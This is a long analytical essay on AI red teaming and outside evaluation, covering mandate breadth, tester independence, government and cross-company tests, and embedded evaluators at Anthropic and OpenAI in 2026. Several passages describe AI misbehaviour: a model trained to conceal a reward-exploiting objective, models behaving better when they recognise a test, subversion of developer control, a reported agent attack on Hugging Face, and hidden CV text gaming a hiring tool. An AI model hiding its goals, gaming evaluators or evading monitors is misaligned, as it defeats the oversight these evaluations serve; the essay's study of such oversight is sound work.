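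Gillespie and colleagues count testers among the people AI can harm. A red teamer may have to think like a trafficker or a racist and then read what the model writes in response. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from similar material. The organisers of the DEF CON event considered it safe partly because nobody used the on-call therapists, but people who need help don't always ask for it. A broad mandate could expose testers to more of this material, so a company that adopts one also has a duty to look after its testers.

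The essay states that it is not based on a dedicated study or internal Microsoft information. The comparison with moderators is a good reason to investigate red teamers' health, on which there was little research, but it can't show how many of them suffer.

### Questioning the organisation

Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. They interviewed 26 practitioners and event participants between August 2023 and May 2024 and observed three public red-teaming events. Will Pearce, a security specialist, told them his job had been to tell organisations that they needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. Another interviewee would ask who made the model, what the company will connect it to and which safeguards surround it.

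The researchers also draw on safety engineering, which studies how dangerous practices become routine. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA had grown used to disregarding signs that something was wrong. An attack on a finished model would not reveal a habit like that.

They object that public events let people test systems only after companies have built them. Their proposal is milder than that of Majumdar and colleagues, because it gives the public an earlier role without asking the red team to consider whether a system should be built. They also suggest judging harms by a "reasonable expectation of safety". A person meets this test if they showed that they expected to be safe, for instance by following the system's usage policy, and if a democratic public would consider that expectation reasonable. Moffatt seems to meet it, because he asked Air Canada's chatbot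 about the airline's fares, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another.

Three of the researchers, including Singh, had also worked on the 2023 brief by Friedler and colleagues, which left much of the work on societal harms to other methods. The two positions are compatible, because the brief concerned the limits of prompting and the later report asks red teams to do more than prompt. They leave open whether a red team should take over that work or only read the results.

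The researchers found interviewees through their own networks and earlier interviewees, so the sample is not representative. Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped produce the report, so the report is not independent support for the plan by Majumdar and colleagues.

### Two reports side by side

The University of Bonn catalogue by Corrêa and Mönig, a possible blueprint for certifying AI systems, has a requirement titled "Red Teaming and Broader Impact Analysis" that treats the two as separate tasks. For red teaming, testers repeatedly act as adversaries during development. Automated attacks may be enough for a low-risk system, but a high-risk one also needs human attackers, and its developer should report what they find. The impact analysis covers the system's social, ethical and environmental consequences, such as the expected effect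 on the job market when technology displaces workers.

The catalogue lists these tasks side by side but keeps them separate. It doesn't assign the attackers to investigate job losses, and it doesn't explain how their findings should change the impact report. Each group can therefore do the work it knows, which supporters of a narrow mandate will probably welcome.

However, some harms arise from a technical flaw and a social effect combined. The red team testing the hiring tool might report that hidden text in a CV raises its score, while the impact assessors predict that the employer will need half as many recruiters. Neither group has to ask whether the remaining recruiters would have time to notice the hidden text.

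### Turning a broad threat into a clause

A mandate to find out whether the hiring tool "makes recruitment unfair" is too vague to test. A usable clause specifies which group is affected, how the harm reaches it, what sign testers can observe, what threshold makes that sign a finding, and who is responsible for the remedy. Singh and colleagues list twelve choices that organisers of a red-team exercise have to make, including who leads it and how to pay the testers, but the list doesn't include setting a threshold or assigning responsibility for the remedy.

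The two clauses below are illustrations, and their thresholds do not come from any law.

| Part of the clause | Career breaks | One tool, three employers |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected group** | Qualified applicants who spent more than a year out of work, many of them as carers | People looking for work in a town whose three main employers use the same tool |
| **Route to harm** | The vendor trained the tool on past hires with unbroken careers, and recruiters never read applications with low scores | A low score costs an applicant an interview at all three employers |
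| **Observable sign** | The share that reaches the interview score, in 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the break | The share of people who applied to all three employers and got no interview |
| **Threshold** | A gap of more than 5 percentage points | More than 50 per cent |
| **Owner of the remedy** | The employer's head of recruitment | The vendor's chief executive |

Suppose that 120 of the 400 applications without a career break reach the interview score (30 per cent), but only 84 of the 400 with one do (21 per cent). The 9-point gap is a finding, and the head of recruitment then has to assign people to read the rejected applications until the vendor corrects the tool. The number of pairs matters. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example", and even with 40 pairs, a result of 12 against 8 could easily be chance.

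Specifying who is harmed and how also helps to prevent a clumsy fix. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. The common explanation was that a hidden step added diversity terms to users' prompts so that pictures of chief executives, for instance, would not all show white men. The fix also affected requests that had nothing to do with the original problem.

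The career-break clause still contains value judgements. Someone has to decide that a break should not count against an applicant, and that a gap of 6 points is too large but one of 4 is tolerable. But a named person makes those decisions before anyone knows the result, and can't quietly change them afterwards.

The clause about three employers concerns structural harm. If 1,000 people apply to all three, and each employer independently chooses 300 to interview, about 343 people would get no interview anywhere (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If all three use the same tool with the same settings, the same 300 people get every interview and 700 get none. Real employers agree about many candidates, so without a shared tool the number would probably fall between 343 and 700. The tool may have scored everyone accurately, and each employer's own records would look the same whether or not the employers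 shared a tool.

Testers would therefore need records from all three employers, and no employer could solve the problem alone. The vendor could encourage its customers to use different criteria, but it may have little reason to. A model developer told Singh and colleagues about a similar difficulty, in which the people who know how to reduce harm work far from those with the power to do it. If nobody with that power will accept the last line of the clause, the threat is a matter for a regulator, and testing for it will achieve little.

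### Where to stop, whom to trust

A mandate that covers societal harms has no natural limit. Testers could follow the hiring tool's effects from applicants to their families, and from there to the town's schools. Majumdar and colleagues reply that organisations do not have to address every risk a red team identifies, and benefit from knowing about the ones they leave alone. But even if an organisation fixes only some of the risks, its red team could still spend a year listing possible harms.

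The five-part clause sets a better limit if the team tests only threats for which someone can fill in every part and passes the rest to others. But the team would then miss harms that nobody has learned to measure, which is the usual complaint about narrow mandates. Setting aside some of the team's time for open exploration would reduce this problem. Singh and colleagues found that practitioners prefer open-ended instructions for discovering unknown harms and specific ones for checking known harms.

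Red teams may also lack the knowledge for this work. Gillespie and colleagues accept that employees who test models may have little training in culture, history, law or ethics. An expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues that some companies recruit testers with no relevant expertise and asked why anyone should believe their results.

The usual reply is to combine people who know AI with people who know the subject and people who know the culture of those affected. A doctor who also works on machine learning pointed out that models can do well on medical exam questions that don't reflect the practice of medicine. Anthropic has partly combined these kinds of expertise by placing its red team beside economists and social scientists.

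This is a good reply about the facts of people's lives, but it doesn't supply a method. Someone who returned to work after caring for a parent may know exactly which question on a form causes trouble and still need a statistician to design the 400 pairs. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitation, so such testers should at least receive proper pay.

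A company can also use a broad mandate to deflect criticism of a launch. "Tested for effects on society" sounds more reassuring than "tested for prompt injection", and it is harder to check. AI companies already advertise their red teams. OpenAI featured its red teaming prominently on the launch page for its video generator Sora in early 2024.

Majumdar and colleagues would guard against this by starting red teaming at a project's inception, when the project is still easy to abandon, and by tracking each finding until someone has verified the fix. They give no example of a red team that stopped a project at that stage, and a team whose members work for the company has obvious reasons not to try. A sceptical manager can check a jailbreak by rerunning it, but will follow advice not to build a product only if they trust the people who give it. A red team with a broad mandate therefore needs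 more independence than one that only looks for technical faults.

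## Whether distance from developers changes what is found

The case for independence rests on the claims that testers further from the developers find faults that closer testers miss, and report faults that closer testers would leave out. There are few direct measurements of either effect in AI red teaming, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews, an experiment in another industry and a few cases in which outsiders tested systems that the company was also testing.

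### Seventeen red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attack AI systems or work closely with those who do. Five were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, five researched red teaming at universities, and two worked for firms that test other companies' systems. The other two were a product manager and an outside expert on crisis management.

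Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after the developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive changes, and managers resisted. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team showed it could interrupt a weather forecasting system. Managers at first thought the team's invented disaster warnings might make good publicity, but when they saw that the flaw was in the system's basic design, they ordered the team to stop.

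Both testers worked for outside firms, but that did not protect them from pressure. A contractor's boss presumably wants to keep the client. In the weather case, the team had already found the flaw, and the pressure affected only what it could do next.

Red teams were also small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team had four part-time interns. Such teams would probably miss faults whoever employed them. One of the contractors said his team began to lead the exercises, instead of the blue team, after he automated part of the work. The team improved without any change in its independence.

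Some participants could test only the terms on a list. At a social media company, four colleagues divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed nothing else. A government project invited the crisis expert to test its chatbot. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. He came from outside, but government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had already decided what he should look for.

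The interviews also support the worry that attackers absorb the developers' way of thinking. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines, fall into "their defense trap" and become less creative. He was a university researcher, though, describing red teamers in general. The crisis expert reported nearly the opposite pressure. A manager told his team to use its imagination and skip any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. A team that follows this advice does not test whether those attacks still work.

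Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women. Some of the pressure they described may come from being new and junior, and the keyword lists may partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. The study also did not compare the faults that in-house and outside teams found. It identifies several ways a company can weaken a red team, but can't show how common they are or how many faults they hide.

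### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The two-year trial of environmental auditors took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

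Even so, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

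Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7 per cent of plants as above the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat visits found 59 per cent above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings from plants in the new scheme were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Because the firms had the same skills under both systems, the difference came from their incentives and not from better auditors joining the new scheme.

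About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up.

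The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise that step. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. Without repeat visits, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

### What carries over to AI testing

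AI companies have much the same power over their testers as the Gujarat plants had over their auditors. The companies control the terms whether they invite the testers or pay them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Gujarat trial gives good reason to expect that some hired red teams would report more if someone else chose and paid them, and it is relevant to who should pay the evaluators embedded in AI companies. It also suggests that rotation and the threat of disqualification are weak protection while the client still hires the testers.

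But every auditor in the trial was an outsider. Duflo and colleagues compared auditors the plants had hired with auditors the researchers had assigned. Their result therefore supports independent testers over contracted ones, but it doesn't show how either would compare with a company's own staff.

An auditor also knows which pollutant to measure and where, so a second measurement at the same outlet can expose a false reading. A red team searches for faults that nobody has listed, so if it reports none and a second team finds one, the first team may have hidden it, missed it or run out of time. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman that could help, in which the person who pays an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator or a company's board could test a red team this way by planting known faults in a copy of the system.

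The fall in emissions depended on something else that AI testers often lack, a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

### Government testers in 2025

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing. Neither government body depended on the companies for its income. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe the work.

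| Testers and target | Access | Duration | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | Early access, then the released product | July 2025 | Two new security flaws |
| UK AISI, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Unreleased safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the monitoring models; OpenAI also switched off account bans | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen detailed reports |
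| Both, on the filters that protect Anthropic's models | Several early versions and later ones, models with and without safeguards, design details, known weaknesses and the filters' scores | About a year | Several kinds of weakness, with no total |

OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The agent's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. The government testers clearly contributed, but without a count of the flaws found in the other testing, nobody can tell whether they found more per hour than the other testers did.

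The government testers also worked closely with the developers. UK AISI met OpenAI's staff about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open to the government teams during critical phases. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI could find some failures that an attacker without its access would have struggled to find. Anthropic likewise concluded that deeper access and longer cooperation allow testers to find more complex flaws. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI also credits its access to tools and safeguard details that the companies do not publish. These tests therefore support giving outsiders an insider's knowledge more strongly than they support keeping them at a distance.

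The companies can also withdraw such access. Anthropic later kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

The two flaws CAISI found show how hard it is to say why outsiders succeed. Its team combined experts in ordinary computer security with experts in AI agents. The team first thought that an attacker could not use the flaws, and discovered otherwise only after more analysis. Their mix of skills may explain the discovery. Their independence may also have helped, because a contractor hoping to please OpenAI could have stopped at the first, reassuring conclusion.

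The companies and institutes wrote the published accounts, and all had reason to present their cooperation as a success. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits the centre's work with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts. A company would be less likely to announce a joint test that found nothing or ended in a dispute.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that Anthropic sells to software developers. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models so that the tests could run.

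A competitor has no commercial reason to flatter a rival's product. But each company knew that its rival was about to publish results on its models too, which may have made both more restrained.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models mostly found weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on. The tests also covered some subjects that OpenAI had given less priority, such as whistleblowing.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models better. In one set of tests, its staff replayed conversations that human red teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did very well, slightly better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had expected because the red teamers had targeted its own models. An outsider who reuses attacks designed for another system may find less than someone who has time to adapt them, so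 when outside testers find few problems, the reason can be that their attacks suit the model poorly.

Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, said it compared findings with OpenAI because test designers have so many choices to make that "no single research team" can explore all the useful ones. That argument would apply equally to a second team inside the same company.

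### Independence, skill or more testers

When an outside team finds something new, the reason could be its independence, its different skills or the extra testers. Longpre and colleagues list these as separate benefits of outside testing. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

If outside testers find or report more because they are independent, the same people would have found or reported less as employees, and the company should change who hires, pays and judges its testers. The Gujarat study is the best evidence for this explanation, but only for what testers report, because nobody in it had to search for an unknown fault.

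Brundage and colleagues note that the effectiveness of red teaming depends on skill. An outside team of specialists may therefore find more problems than six junior employees because of its skill, regardless of who pays it. In that case, the company could improve its own team by hiring the specialists or training its staff.

The effect of adding testers is easy to overlook because it occurs even when the teams are equally good and find faults in the same way. Suppose a model has 100 faults and any competent team has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one. The company's team finds about 30. An outside team also finds about 30, of which the company's team has already found about 9, so it adds about 21. A second in-house team would also have added about 21, so these new faults don't show that outsiders see what insiders cannot. In practice some faults are easier to find than others, so two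 teams would overlap more and the second would add fewer.

Published tests differ in too many other ways to distinguish between these explanations. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments that vary widely in scope, access and rigour, and the companies' reports often leave out how the testers worked. UK AISI had months and internal documents, while other outside evaluators have had little information and very short deadlines. If those evaluators find less than a company's staff, their distance from the developers may not be the cause.

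### A trial that would tell them apart

A randomised trial could give every team the same budget, access and time. The organisers might recruit 120 red teamers who do not already work for an AI developer. They would form 20 teams of three specialists in attacking AI models and 20 mixed teams, each with one such specialist and two people from other fields, such as network security or biology. They would assign people to teams at random within each field.

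The organisers would then randomly place half the teams of each kind under the developer's product group, which would pay them, rate their work and decide whether to rehire them. A separate fund would pay the other teams the same wage, and an outside body would rate their work and decide on rehiring. All 40 teams would attack the same version of the model for four weeks without seeing one another's results. Nobody would repair the model during those weeks, so the same faults would be there for every team to find.

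| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Teams under the product group and teams under the outside body, with the same mix of skills | The teams under the outside body find or report more |
| Skill | Mixed teams and specialist teams under the same management | One kind of team finds more faults, or different ones |
| More testers | The combined findings of two product-group teams and of one team from each side, with the same mix of skills | Both pairs find about the same number of different faults, and more than one team alone |

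The last comparison pairs teams after the trial by combining their lists and removing duplicates. Each pair cost the same, so no pair benefits from a larger budget.

Judges who don't know which team sent a report would rerun each attack and grade the fault on a scale fixed in advance. The organisers would also keep complete logs. If a successful attack appeared in a team's log but not in its report, they would know the team had left it out. Few attempts in a sensitive area would suggest that the team tested that area gently. Planting faults in the model beforehand would let the organisers measure what share of them each team found.

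A study of forty teams could detect only fairly large effects. If teams found 12 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 4, comparing 20 teams with 20 others would reliably detect a difference of about three or four faults, but would probably miss a difference of one. The attacks would take roughly ten person-years, which a large developer or a government could fund.

Independence is hard to define. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) defines it by who sets the tasks and scoring, who controls the computers and access to the model, and whether testers can publish, repeat and continue their work. In one international exercise, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform and Kenya did not set the scoring. A trial that gave all teams equal access and common scoring would deliberately remove these differences, so it would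 measure the effect of who pays and judges the testers, but not the effect of a developer controlling what outsiders may see.

Four weeks is also too short for attackers to absorb the developers' habits, and temporary staff have no shares in the company or long career there to protect, so the trial would probably understate both effects. The organisers could keep some teams beside the developers for a year and then test them again on a new model. Europe's bank regulators could make a rougher comparison sooner, since some banks alternate between their own testers and outside ones, although a bank's systems may change a good deal between tests.

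## What outside testers may see and publish

Anyone with an ordinary account can attack a released model, at the risk of losing the account, and publish the results. Such a tester can't see the training data, the models the company keeps for itself or the records of what those models did. Testers need the company's consent to see these, and the company can choose who gets access, limit what they look at, remove passages from their report and later end the arrangement. Deeper access therefore makes findings better informed but gives the company more influence over them.

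Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

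Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version was developed, so no test of that version could have caught it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

### The auditing game

Anthropic ran one of the few experiments on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a flaw and asked four teams to find it.

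The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal this. The finished model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted. It added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and it also exploited quirks that it had read about but hadn't been trained to exploit.

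Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective, without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal parameters and search its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, did not find it.

The three successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity. Because they all had both the parameters and the data, the game can't show which mattered more. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may also have been due to less skill or worse luck. The researchers had planted the flaw partly through documents in the training data, which made that data an unusually good place to look. In 2025, the British government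 testers and Anthropic concluded from their joint work that testers with deeper access find more complex faults, and the result still fits that conclusion.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

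Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than what either chief executive had promised, because a company could work with an outside evaluator and show it very little.

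### METR at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluation group, had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times, on varying terms. In March 2026, it read the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). In September, it summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). For those tests, METR had ten business days with the model, benchmark scores from Anthropic and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

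Anthropic had even more power over a review that METR published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know while writing that the company can stop publication.

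Jurkovic and colleagues had begun that work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement on 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. They could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive material but gave up its veto over METR's conclusions.

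Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a doubtful fit. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a commercial partnership in which the two companies would form a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude. Accenture has many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic, so it may not depend on Anthropic in the sense the criteria mean. But it makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, and a damaging report on Claude could reduce its sales. NIST's test for penetration testers, which rules out even a perceived conflict of interest, would probably exclude it.

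### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

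METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alarms that OpenAI's monitors raised. The two organisations also plan a second assessment, of the monitors.

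Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring. Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests its people value working for themselves. In the terms used for other testers, Goodfire is closer to a second party than a third.

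The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal data and about 15 interviews; from October, nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
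| **Choice of questions** | METR controls its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic can decline requests for data | Four agreed claims about subversion | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| **Payment** | None for the first assessment, apart from free use of models | Unclear | None, but OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace |
| **Redaction right** | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
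| **Right to disclose redactions** | Yes, and whether findings depended on the missing material | Yes, and how the redactions affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| **Duration** | 11 weeks for the first assessment; Amodei pledged ongoing access | 4 months | 6 weeks from early December |

All three evaluators can tell readers that something is missing. Suppose an evaluator draws a conclusion from ten pieces of evidence and the company removes seven. If the evaluator couldn't disclose this, its conclusion would seem to rest on three weak points, and readers might dismiss it. Disclosure at least lets readers know that the evaluator saw more than they can.

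The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is harder to offset. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. The danger Apollo describes begins before release. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. Its report will list every request for further access and OpenAI's answer.

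### Whether this is an employee's access

Transluce denies that its access is "employee-level" or "employee-like". Other researchers noticed the gap between the November agreements and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

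Under Apollo's rules, its staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They may not publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

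The rule on confirmation can keep rumours out of a report. But it puts an employee in a difficult position if the information is true, embarrassing and impossible to document. The request for confirmation may reveal the employee's name or role to managers.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would see "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Mowshowitz accepts that the partners are credible, that the questions are worthwhile and that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he concludes that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised, and worries that OpenAI cited the White House accord to justify it without mentioning the stronger pledge.

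### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October had already raised the question of what employees may tell evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

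The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or whether the penalty was fair. Either way, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR may say less to the next evaluator, whatever the agreement allows.

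Some unfavourable findings about OpenAI still became public that month. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an embedded evaluator can publish. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. If models increasingly help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before outsiders have time to assess them.

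According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full-time. They used records and interviews to study internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

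METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

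METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report helped the public learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version, released in August, said that the speedup was considerable but that the pace had not yet doubled. It did not show how close to doubling Anthropic thought it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

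METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the released ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

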